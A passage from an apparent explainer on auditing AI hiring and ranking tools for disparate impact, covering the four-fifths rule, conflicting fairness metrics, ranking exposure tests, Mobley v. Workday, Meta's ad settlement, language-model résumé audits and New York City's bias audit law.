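Courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted the technical criticism of the rule and wrote that it had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Appeals courts have taken the same view. A ratio below four-fifths can be enough to require an employer to justify its practice, but it may not be enough if few people applied.

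A ratio above four-fifths does not rule out a disparate impact either. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets had tested positive for cocaine, compared with about 0.3% of white ones. Black officers and cadets therefore passed at about 99% of the white rate, far above the threshold. But the difference over eight years of testing was statistically significant, and the appeals court held that this was enough to establish a disparate impact, without requiring practical significance as well. The city could still try to justify the test.

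The decision shows why comparing only the rates of favourable outcomes can mislead. Almost everyone passed, so the ratio of pass rates was unlikely to be low, but Black officers were more than four times as likely to face losing their jobs. When a tool rejects or penalises only a few people, an auditor should also compare the rates of adverse outcomes.

The rule is now losing its official basis. In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance on AI hiring tools that, according to Raghavan and Kim, reiterated that the rule is no substitute for a significance test. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has since removed the document from its website. The agency is also withdrawing the Guidelines, though National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that, according to the agency's own summary, other agencies may keep applying them. The courts never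 relied on the rule as a legal definition, so its withdrawal should barely change how a private claimant proves a disparity.

### "The disparate impact metric"

Many programmers know the rule from software, where it often appears under the name "disparate impact". Watkins and Chen object to this because in law, disparate impact is a whole body of doctrine, of which a statistical comparison is only the beginning. They trace the metric to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which states that a dataset "has disparate impact" if

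P(Ŷ = 1 | minority) / P(Ŷ = 1 | majority) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen find that the formula departs from the text of the Guidelines in several ways. The Guidelines describe what agencies will "generally" regard as evidence, while the formula is a definition. The formula also applies to any decision, not just employment decisions, and it compares two groups, whereas the Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest rate.

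The last change can hide a disparity. Suppose the employer in the agencies' example had 100 American Indian, 300 Hispanic and 300 Black applicants. It would have hired 342 of the 700, or 48.9%, which is 0.81 of the white rate. The employer would pass, although the ratio for American Indian applicants is 0.75. Using the majority as the reference group is also a problem, because the majority does not always have the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the formula gives 1.67 and the employer passes, even though the majority's impact ratio is 0.60.

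Watkins and Chen surveyed seven toolkits and commercial products in February 2022, and six of them suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called the ratio "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, so a model could "pass" on its false positive rates under a threshold that no agency had adopted for them. A commercial monitor for mortgage lending used the ratio too. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered the ratio without a threshold, but Watkins and Chen found one data scientist who wanted one and took 80% from a different toolkit.

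Watkins and Chen are right that the ratio's name can lead a developer to mistake a passing ratio for a legal conclusion, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The open-source packages in the survey had more than 600,000 downloads, but Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on the effects and that it is hard to establish how far the 2015 paper influenced the toolkits. Feldman and colleagues also stated that they chose the four-fifths value only for notational convenience. The ratio is still useful to report, as long as it is labelled an impact ratio and shown for every group.

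### Designing a model to pass the test

A court compares selection rates after an employer has made its decisions. Developers increasingly make the same comparison in advance and adjust the model until it passes. Some use algorithms that search for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. More often, according to Raghavan and Kim, a vendor builds a model, tests it, removes the inputs that contribute to the gap in selection rates, and repeats the process until the gap is no longer significant.

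Raghavan and Kim argue that selection rates make a poor design target, and their objections apply to significance tests as well as to the four-fifths rule. One objection is that selection rates don't measure accuracy, a weakness that Hardt and colleagues also found in demographic parity. Even a useless model that selects people at random will tend to have equal selection rates across groups.

Another objection is that a model passes the test only on a particular dataset. A tool with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta, where different people apply, and the rates in New York may change within a few years. This also makes the test easy to manipulate. Suppose the tool in the running example interviews everyone above a fixed score, and the vendor adds 40 strong applicants from group B to the test data, 20 of whom score above the cut-off. B's rate rises to 48 out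 of 440, or 10.9%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.58 to 0.91, although the tool has not changed. A vendor could also avoid a statistically significant result by testing on a small sample, since the original rates among 100 applicants give a z of only 0.8.

A tool can also pass because of the cut-off at which it is tested. Most tools produce a score, and the relative selection rates usually vary with the cut-off. A vendor can test the model at a cut-off where the rates happen to be close, while the employer uses a different one or interviews people in order of their scores. If the employer interviews in score order, an applicant's position in the list matters as well.

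Some tools have no clear set of applicants, such as software that searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. The vendor could compare those ten with everyone on the platform, with people in the same industry, or only with people who have suitable qualifications, and could choose whichever comparison makes its tool look best.

Raghavan and Kim don't want auditors to stop comparing selection rates. The comparison needs no record of who was truly qualified, so biased records of past performance cannot distort it. They propose that an audit before release should also report three other things:

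- *Predictive validity*: how accurately the model predicts the outcome, measured at the cut-off that the employer will actually use.
- *Differential validity*: how that accuracy differs between groups.
- *Subgroup calibration*: whether people with the same score have the same outcomes, whichever group they belong to.

Their reason is that developers have information that nobody will have later. To train a model that predicts whether employees stay for two years, a developer needs records of who stayed. After release, the employer never learns whether the people it rejected would have stayed.

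The advantage is smaller than it sounds because the training records usually have the same gap, covering people an employer hired but not those it rejected. If an employer used to accept only exceptional candidates from group B, a model may look accurate for the members of B in its records and still misjudge ordinary applicants from that group. Raghavan and Kim recognise that the test data may not resemble future applicants, and recommend that passing an audit should never protect a company from a later claim. It is sensible to calculate all the measures before release and compare selection rates again once real people have applied.

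### Why the metrics conflict

An auditor who calculates several metrics will often find that the model passes some and fails others, and better engineering cannot always prevent this. Suppose a different tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, where 50% of group A and 25% of group B are qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds.

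The tool selects 400 of the 500 qualified applicants in group A and 100 of the 500 unqualified ones. Its selection rate for the group is 50%, and 80% of the 500 people selected are qualified. It selects 200 of the 250 qualified applicants in group B and 150 of the 750 unqualified ones. Its selection rate for that group is 35%, and 57% of the 350 people selected are qualified. The impact ratio is 0.70. The tool makes errors at the same rates for both groups, yet it fails the four-fifths rule, demographic parity and predictive parity.

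The developer can fix any one of these failures only by creating or worsening another. The table shows three ways to treat group B, with group A unchanged. *Precision* is the share of selected people who are qualified, which predictive parity compares across groups.

| | Selected, of 1,000 | Impact ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
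| Group A | 500 | – | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, equalized odds | 350 | 0.70 | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Group B, equal precision | 250 | 0.50 | 80% | 6.7% | 80% |
| Group B, equal selection rates, at best | 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 33% | 50% |

To raise precision for group B to 80% while still selecting 80% of B's qualified applicants, the tool must select fewer unqualified people from B. This lowers the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.50. To equalise selection rates, the tool must select 500 people from B, which has only 250 qualified applicants, so precision for B cannot exceed 50%.

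Chouldechova's 2017 proof, mentioned earlier, explains the pattern. If b is a group's base rate, the definitions of the metrics imply that

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false positive rates can differ only because of b/(1 − b). That factor is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B, which is why their false positive rates in the table are 20% and 6.7%. When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold only in special cases, such as a tool that makes no mistakes.

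Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). They considered three conditions. The first is that the score is *calibrated* within each group, so that among people in the group with a score of 0.7, about 70% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

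Both papers responded partly to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. The proofs show that both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

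These results prove only that certain equalities cannot all hold at once, though people sometimes cite them as proof that fair algorithms are impossible. A developer can still satisfy any one of the metrics, and some pairs are compatible, such as equal precision and equal true positive rates in the table. The conflict can also be small. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, the same error rates would give an impact ratio of 0.94 and precision of 80% and 77%, differences that few courts would care about.

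The proofs also don't explain why base rates differ. They take the recorded outcomes as given, though these may be biased. A vendor that blames "the mathematics" for a gap still has to show that its records measure real qualifications. Nor do the proofs establish that the vendor's model has the smallest possible gap for its level of accuracy. They don't rule out Raghavan and Kim's proposal either, because it requires companies to report calibration and accuracy for each group but doesn't require all the figures to be equal.

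### Which metric answers which legal question

The law does not require a tool to satisfy every metric. Courts consider the disparity first and then its justification, and different metrics are relevant at each step.

| Legal step | What the court has to decide | Relevant figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First showing | Whether the practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage | Selection rates, impact ratio, significance test |
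| Justification | Whether the score predicts something that the job really requires | Error rates, predictive parity and calibration, for each group |
| Alternative | Whether another practice would work as well with less disparity | Selection rates and accuracy for each option |

In a claim over the tool with base rates of 50% and 25%, rejected applicants from group B would begin with the impact ratio of 0.70. The employer could not rebut this initial case by pointing to equal error rates, because the applicants need to show only that the tool selects their group less often. Equal error rates would help the employer justify the tool, since they suggest that it recognises qualified people equally well in both groups. The applicants could reply that "qualified" in the employer's data means a high rating from a manager, not good work. EU and British law make a similar distinction, with selection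 rates relevant to particular disadvantage and error rates to proportionality.

This division is also why passing the first step is weak evidence of fairness. If a tool selects from group B at random but at the same rate as from group A, members of B can't point to a lower selection rate, and a court may never consider the tool's accuracy. An auditor who doesn't have to follow the order of a lawsuit can still check how accurately the tool selects from B.

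If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading of Title VII, employers would rarely need error rates to justify a tool, because a plausible link to the job would be enough. Selection rates would still matter, because the Office's opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence from which a court may infer intentional discrimination.

The boundary between the steps depends on whom the court counts as an applicant. If the court compares only qualified people, the selection rate becomes the true positive rate, so the court decides the first showing with a metric that normally bears on justification. In the original running example, 200 members of A and 100 members of B were supposedly qualified, and the tool interviewed 25% of the qualified people in each group. The impact ratio is 0.58 among all applicants but 1.00 among the qualified ones.

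Limiting the comparison in this way raises the same problem as conditioning on experience. It is reasonable if "qualified" means holding a licence the law requires for the job, but not if the employer defines "qualified" using the requirement the applicants are challenging.

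## Testing for a disparity in a ranking

Calculating a selection rate requires a clear line between the applicants a tool selects and those it rejects. Many hiring tools draw no such line and only rank applicants from the best match to the worst. A recruiter reads the list from the top and stops once enough people look promising, so an applicant in 300th place may have no better chance than one the software rejected.

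Even when a recruiter stops at a fixed point in the list, order matters above that point, because the first person gets more attention than the tenth. An applicant's place also depends on the other applicants, so someone whose score stays the same will drop when higher-scoring people apply, and nobody can move up without moving someone else down. Finally, a person usually makes the last choice, so the company that built the ranking can argue that its software never rejected anyone.

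### How the impact ratio changes with the cut-off

The hiring tool in the running example put 72 people from group A and 28 from group B in its top 100. Suppose the rest of its ranking looks like this:

| Applicants the employer contacts | From A (of 600) | From B (of 400) | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.5% and 0.25% | 0.17 | 1.9 |
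| First 50 | 38 | 12 | 6.3% and 3.0% | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| First 100 | 72 | 28 | 12.0% and 7.0% | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| First 200 | 138 | 62 | 23.0% and 15.5% | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| First 400 | 258 | 142 | 43.0% and 35.5% | 0.83 | 2.4 |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every row. The tool passes the four-fifths rule when a vendor tests it with a cutoff of 400 applicants, but an employer that phones the ten highest-ranked applicants speaks to one member of group B.

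The first row has the worst ratio, but it is also the only row that is not statistically significant by conventional standards, because ten people are too few to rule out chance. An employer with a single vacancy may therefore never have enough evidence about the part of the list that matters most. A vendor can get a large enough sample by pooling the first ten places from hundreds of similar vacancies.

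An auditor should calculate and report the ratio at several depths that recruiters actually reach, which the employer's logs will often show. Under New York City's hiring law, auditors instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which in this example is the 500th place.

### Exposure

*Exposure* is the attention that a ranked person or item can expect to receive, given its position. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give each position a weight equal to the share of users who examine whatever appears there. A common assumption, which comes from the evaluation of search engines, is

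weight = 1/log₂(1 + rank)

The first place then has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the tool shows the recruiter ten of them, five from each group. All five from group A come first. The total exposure of each group is the sum of its weights:

A: 1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500 + 0.431 + 0.387 ≈ 2.95

B: 0.356 + 0.333 + 0.315 + 0.301 + 0.289 ≈ 1.60

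The selection rate is 5% for both groups, so demographic parity holds and the impact ratio is 1.00, but the exposure ratio is about 0.54. Even if the two groups alternated down the ranking, starting with A, the exposure ratio would be only 0.80, because only one group can hold first place, which has more than a fifth of the total weight.

Small differences in score can produce gaps of this size. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. The share of employers who would find each applicant relevant is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the men and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the women. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places, where their average weight is 0.71, against 0.39 for the women. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which is roughly the difference between the two averages. The ratio of the averages is 0.55, so the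 women get 45% less exposure when their average relevance is 0.03 lower.

The exposure ratio depends heavily on the weights. If attention fell in proportion to 1/rank, the ratio in the ten-place list would be 0.28. If the recruiter read all ten profiles with equal care, it would be 1.00. Singh and Joachims point out that a platform can estimate the real weights with an experiment. An employer could start with its records of which profiles recruiters open.

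No American or European rule sets a threshold for exposure, and applying the four-fifths rule to it would repeat the toolkits' mistake of using that rule for statistics it was never meant for. A court would probably care more about who got interviews. Exposure is most useful when the tester lacks interview data, as a vendor often will, or when the interviews show a gap and the tester wants to know whether the order of the list helped cause it.

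### Testing every prefix of the list

Another approach, from Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) in *FA\*IR*, uses no weights. It counts how many members of a protected group appear in the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on. Each of these shortened lists is called a *prefix*. A ranking fails if any prefix contains suspiciously few members of the group.

To decide what is suspicious, the tester chooses a target proportion p and a significance level α. The comparison is with a list that someone fills by tossing a coin for each place, where the coin picks the protected group with probability p. If the first i places contain b members of the group, the prefix passes when

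F(b; i, p) > α

Here F is the probability that i tosses produce b or fewer members. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the test gives a minimum count for each prefix, and the tester can compare these minimums with the counts in the ten-place list above.

| Places counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
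| Actual from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first three places could easily include no one from B by luck, since the chance is 12.5%. For the first four places the chance falls to 6.25%, so the list fails the test at the fourth place. It also fails at the fifth but passes from the sixth on, so a tester who checked only the full ten would find nothing wrong.

A list that came from coin tosses would fail at least one of the ten tests in the table above about 13% of the time, not the intended 10%. The usual corrections for repeated testing assume that the tests are independent, but these tests aren't, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. Zehlike and colleagues therefore calculate the exact chance that a fair list fails and lower the significance level for each prefix until the overall rate is right. With p = 0.5, a list of 100 needs a level of about 2% per prefix,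 and a list of 1,000 needs about 1%. For very short lists, often no level gives exactly the intended rate. With ten places, a level of 6% per prefix brings the overall rate down to 7.5%, and the example still fails, at the fifth place.

Zehlike and colleagues applied the uncorrected test to XING, a job platform used mainly in German-speaking countries. A search for economists returned a woman in first place and then nine men, although women made up 27% of the first 40 results. With p = 0.4, the list failed at the ninth place, where the test requires a second woman. A search for copywriters also returned one woman in the first ten and 27% women in the first 40, but it failed at the fifth place because the first woman was seventh.

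The value of p has to come from outside the test. Zehlike and colleagues expect a law or a voluntary commitment to set it, such as Spain's requirement that women make up at least 40% of the candidates on many electoral lists. For a disparate impact audit, the natural choice is the group's share of applicants. An employer might prefer its share of *qualified* applicants, which again raises the question of who defines "qualified". The test is also one-sided and detects only whether a ranking has too few members of the protected group, so an auditor has to run it separately for each group.

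A re-ranking algorithm can use the same table. It keeps one queue for each group, sorted by score. It fills each place with the highest-scoring person left in either queue, unless the table requires someone from the protected group, when it takes the highest scorer from that group's queue. In the ten-place example, it would move B's strongest applicant from sixth place to fourth and two members of A down one place each. The list would then pass the statistical test, but the exposure ratio would rise only from 0.54 to 0.58, because the algorithm changes the order only as much as the test requires. Whether an employer may lawfully reorder people by group is a separate question.

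### Constraints on exposure

Singh and Joachims also build rankings to a standard, but they constrain attention directly. A single list can rarely give two groups exactly equal exposure, so they use a lottery over lists. If P(i, j) is the probability that person i appears in place j, and v(j) is the weight of that place, then

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) × v(j), summed over all places j

The algorithm searches for the probabilities that make the list as useful as possible to the employer while satisfying a fairness constraint. It then breaks those probabilities down into a small set of ordinary rankings, each with a chance of appearing, and draws one for each user.

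They propose three constraints, all of which compare group averages:

- *Equal exposure*: both groups receive the same average exposure.
- *Exposure in proportion to relevance*: average exposure divided by average relevance is the same for both groups.
- *Clicks in proportion to relevance*: the average click rate divided by average relevance is the same for both groups. A click requires the user both to see a person and to find them relevant, so its probability is exposure times relevance.

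Suppose everyone in group A has a relevance of 0.8 and everyone in group B has 0.5.

| Constraint | Exposure, A to B | Clicks, A to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal exposure | 1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 1.6 to 1 | 2.56 to 1 |
| Clicks in proportion to relevance | 1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Proportional exposure counts relevance twice, once in deciding who gets seen and again when the employer decides whom to click. The other two rows agree only because everyone within a group is equally relevant. When relevance varies within a group, the click constraint gives more weight to the exposure of the group's most relevant members.

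The loss to employers varies greatly. In the example of the six software applicants, equal exposure made the list about 0.4% less useful. But this constraint ignores relevance, so it would require the same mixture of men and women even if almost no employer wanted the women, making the list much less useful. Proportional exposure may be impossible to achieve. In the ten-place list, no order can give A more than 1.85 times B's exposure, so if A were twice as relevant as B, no lottery would satisfy the constraint.

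A lottery is also fair only on average. A platform could satisfy equal exposure by showing half of employers a list with A on top and the other half a list with B on top. That may be acceptable for a popular search that runs thousands of times. But when one recruiter searches once to fill a vacancy, the applicants at the bottom of the list would benefit little from a different ranking that someone else might have seen.

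### Why "disparate impact" means something else here

Singh and Joachims call proportional exposure a "disparate treatment" constraint and proportional clicks a "disparate impact" constraint, but neither is the legal doctrine of that name. They use "treatment" as a medical researcher would, for what a person receives (exposure), and "impact" for its effect (clicks). A company that uses each applicant's group to satisfy the "disparate treatment" constraint might be liable for disparate treatment in the legal sense.

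The "disparate impact" constraint departs from the law less obviously. In the table, it holds when members of B get 62.5% as many clicks as members of A. If clicks were interviews, the impact ratio would be 0.63, and the employer would probably have to justify its relevance scores in court. Under the constraint, relevance is enough to justify the gap, provided the gap is no larger than relevance would explain.

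This matters most when the relevance scores are biased. For Singh and Joachims, a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers find the applicant relevant, whatever their reasons. They acknowledge in a footnote that the men's tiny advantage might exist because 3% of employers are prejudiced, but they do not address that problem.

Suppose applicants from groups A and B are equally good, and 80% of employers would want a typical applicant from either group on merit, but a quarter of those employers refuse to consider anyone from B. The relevance scores are then 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Proportional exposure gives B 75% of A's exposure, so B gets about 56% of A's clicks. The prejudice of some employers has reduced B's visibility to all the others. Under equal exposure, B would lose clicks only from the employers who refuse to consider it, and would get 75% of A's clicks.

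In practice, a platform estimates relevance from past behaviour such as clicks. People whom the old ranking placed low received few clicks partly because few recruiters saw them. Singh and Joachims note that statistical methods can correct for this lack of visibility. If a recruiter saw a profile and skipped it because of the applicant's name, those methods leave that bias in the estimate.

### Mobley v. Workday

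The leading American case on ranking software concerns Workday, which supplies recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through its platform. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes one application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected within the hour. Judge Rita Lin thought the timing suggested an automated decision.

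Workday argued that it wasn't Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Lin held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional hiring task of rejecting or advancing candidates. Otherwise, Lin reasoned, companies could escape liability by handing the decision to someone else's software. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Cooley reports that Lin considered it enough at that stage that Mobley's applications to many different employers had failed and that Workday was the "common denominator".

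Under the agency theory, Workday wouldn't be liable if its software merely applied criteria the employer chose, as a spreadsheet would. The case therefore depends partly on how much of the ranking comes from Workday's models and how much from the customer's settings.

The collective age claim that Lin allowed in May 2025 covers applicants who were "denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) gives that phrase three parts:

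1. Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

Under this definition, an applicant can belong to the group without proving that the software rejected anyone. Applicants who ask a court to stop the practice also don't have to show that they would have got the job. Their injury is that they lost the chance to compete on an equal footing, which is closer to a loss of exposure than to a loss of selection. But the order decided only who could receive notice of the case and join it. It relied largely on allegations, and the applicants still have to prove a disparity.

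The definition also doesn't set a cut-off. One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether any label below "strong" counts as a denial and told the parties to try to agree. The answer could decide the case, because the impact ratio depends on the cut-off. Suppose the tool rates 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants. If only "strong" counts as a pass, 90 older and 150 younger applicants pass, and the impact ratio is 0.60. If "good" also counts, 400 and 460 pass, and the ratio is 0.87. If "fair" counts too, 800 and 820 pass, and the ratio is 0.98.

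Two months later the court's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025) widened the group. According to HR Dive, the group now includes people whom HiredScore's AI features scored or ranked, although Workday, which bought that technology after Mobley sued, argued that the HiredScore algorithms were materially different. If results are pooled across products, a disparity in one product could disappear in the average, as it could with pooled job openings.

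Several rulings in 2026 also went mostly against Workday. On March 6, Lin held that the federal age statute covers disparate impact claims by job applicants, although the appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago had held that it does not. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this unsurprising, since many courts and the EEOC had long read the statute Lin's way. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that on June 22 Lin let applicants from other states rely on California law because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. Lin also let stand a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for disability.

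On June 1, a judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that tests through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep a bad result from claimants, but it will generally struggle to use a good result in its defence while withholding the rest.

On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers for Workday's recruiting product in 2024. With this many applications, the parties will probably argue about the size and cause of any gap rather than its statistical significance.

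Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes the classes, describing itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that different companies built the disputed features using different training data, and that each customer enables and configures them separately. In the other, Workday asks the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It contends that, for most of them, no evidence shows that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

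Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would be similar whatever the software did. A useful comparison would test whether the gap in outcomes between all older and younger applicants is wider at employers that use the feature, or whether it widened when an employer turned the feature on.

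The plaintiffs haven't made that comparison for age either. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy for age. Without some such estimate, 15,000 people may share an age claim based on a disparity that nobody can measure.

The argument that recruiters make the final decision has more support in law than in psychology. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose candidates of different races at about the same rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't recruiters filling real jobs, but the results make it hard to assume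 that a human making the final decision will correct a biased ranking.

### The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements

Advertising platforms also rank advertisements. When someone opens Facebook, its software chooses among competing advertisements, partly by predicting which ones that person will respond to. A landlord can therefore target an advertisement at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group.

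In June 2022 the U.S. Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and stopped offering a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the *eligible audience*, the people who fit the advertiser's targeting choices, with the people who actually see the advertisement, and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. The settlement measures viewing by counting impressions, so it needs no assumption about how attention falls with position in a ranking.

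The agreed metric, *variance*, is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the audience that saw the ads to match the eligible audience. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 43% of the impressions, the variance for sex is 7%. In January 2023 the parties set targets for the end of that year. Variance had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing advertisements that the system covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them. An outside reviewer would check compliance, and court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

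These targets allow large disparities. Suppose women are half the eligible audience and receive 40% of the impressions. The variance is 10%, so the advertisement meets the standard, but an eligible woman receives on average 0.67 times as many impressions as an eligible man. The disparity can be larger for small groups. If a minority makes up 12% of the eligible audience and receives 2% of the impressions, the variance is also 10%, but the ratio is about 0.15. The metric was a negotiated compromise and set no legal precedent, but another platform that adopted it should also report the ratio for each group.

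In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. They object that the settlement counts impressions instead of individuals, so showing an advertisement five times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to each of five women. They also object that a platform could meet the targets by reducing everyone's access. Their alternative, which splits the advertiser's budget among groups, reached more people at a lower cost.

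### Auditing language models that rank applicants

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to score or compare résumés, without a specialised product like Workday's. Researchers usually audit these models by changing the name on a résumé and keeping the rest the same, so any difference in the result must come from the name or from chance.

Jiafu An and colleagues used this method in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that suggested a race and sex. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar experience, education and skills, and lower scores to Black men. If an employer used a cut-off score to decide whom to hire, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by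 roughly one to three percentage points. At an employer that accepts 6% of its applicants, a drop of three points could halve an applicant's chance.

Comparing two people is closer to what a ranking does. David Rozado, in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2025), gave 22 models a job description and two suitable résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He covered 70 occupations and presented each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, for a total of 30,800 decisions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time.

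They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than sex had. An employer that enters résumés in a particular order, such as employee referrals first, could therefore produce a disparity between groups even if the model didn't respond to race or sex. Shuffling the order and averaging several runs would remove much of the problem, and an auditor should check whether the employer does so.

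Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the figures may not describe what an employer uses today. Even with newer models, swapping names shows only whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently, which is evidence about something like disparate treatment. Real applicants from different groups send in different résumés, so a model that ignored names completely could still rank women lower for career breaks or older applicants lower for unfamiliar job titles. To find that, an auditor would have to run the model on a real pool of applicants and count how many from each group rank near the top.

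## Reading a bias audit: New York City's hiring law

A *bias audit* is a formal test of a system for disparities between groups, often done by an outside party. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain one for some hiring tools and publish the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law of its kind in the world. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. DCWP's rule specifies the impact ratio as the measure, so published audits contain similar tables, and a reader who knows the rule can check much of an audit themselves.

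### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence.

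An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives a score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if it gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's rating. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can rarely check it.

The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific job. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer does not need an audit to use software that searches a résumé bank or invites applications. Employers and employment agencies are responsible for having their tools audited. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers to share, but it does not have to.

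Audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. They don't have to cover age or disability, so an employer could comply with the law without publishing anything relevant to the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Who may audit, and what employers must publish

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors.

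In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues draw on their experience of conducting these audits at the firm BABL AI. They write that an auditor can either test the tool directly or verify the evidence from the company's own tests. They favour verification, partly because auditors may struggle to judge their own tests impartially, but accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. When an auditor verifies the company's tests, a favourable opinion may mean only that the company tested its tool properly, whatever disparity it found.

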